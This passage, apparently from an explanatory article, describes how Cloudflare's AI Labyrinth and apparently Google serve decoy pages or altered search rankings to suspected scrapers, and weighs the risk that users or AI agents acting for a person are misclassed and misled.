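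Cloudflare leaves the decoy feature off unless a customer turns it on. It hides the links from human visitors and shows them only to suspected scrapers, so verified crawlers see the ordinary site. *AI Labyrinth*, Cloudflare's documentation from August 2026, adds that the links are tagged so that well-behaved crawlers won't follow them. AI agents that fetch a page for one person are harder to keep away from the decoys because they can look much like scrapers. Someone who asks an assistant about a shop's returns policy could get an answer based on a decoy page about biology. Cloudflare planned to make later decoys blend in better with the sites around them, which would fool more scrapers but also make such mistakes harder to notice.

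The swapped Google results have fewer of these protections. The listed websites are real, but nothing on the page indicates that the ranking is unusual, so a person wrongly classed as a robot would have no reason to doubt it. Such a mistake could plausibly happen, because rank trackers route their searches through home internet connections to look like ordinary users. Google could avoid the problem by openly refusing the search or asking visitors to prove they are human. Either response would warn scrapers that Google had detected them, but an ordinary user who met one by mistake would at least know that the search had failed.
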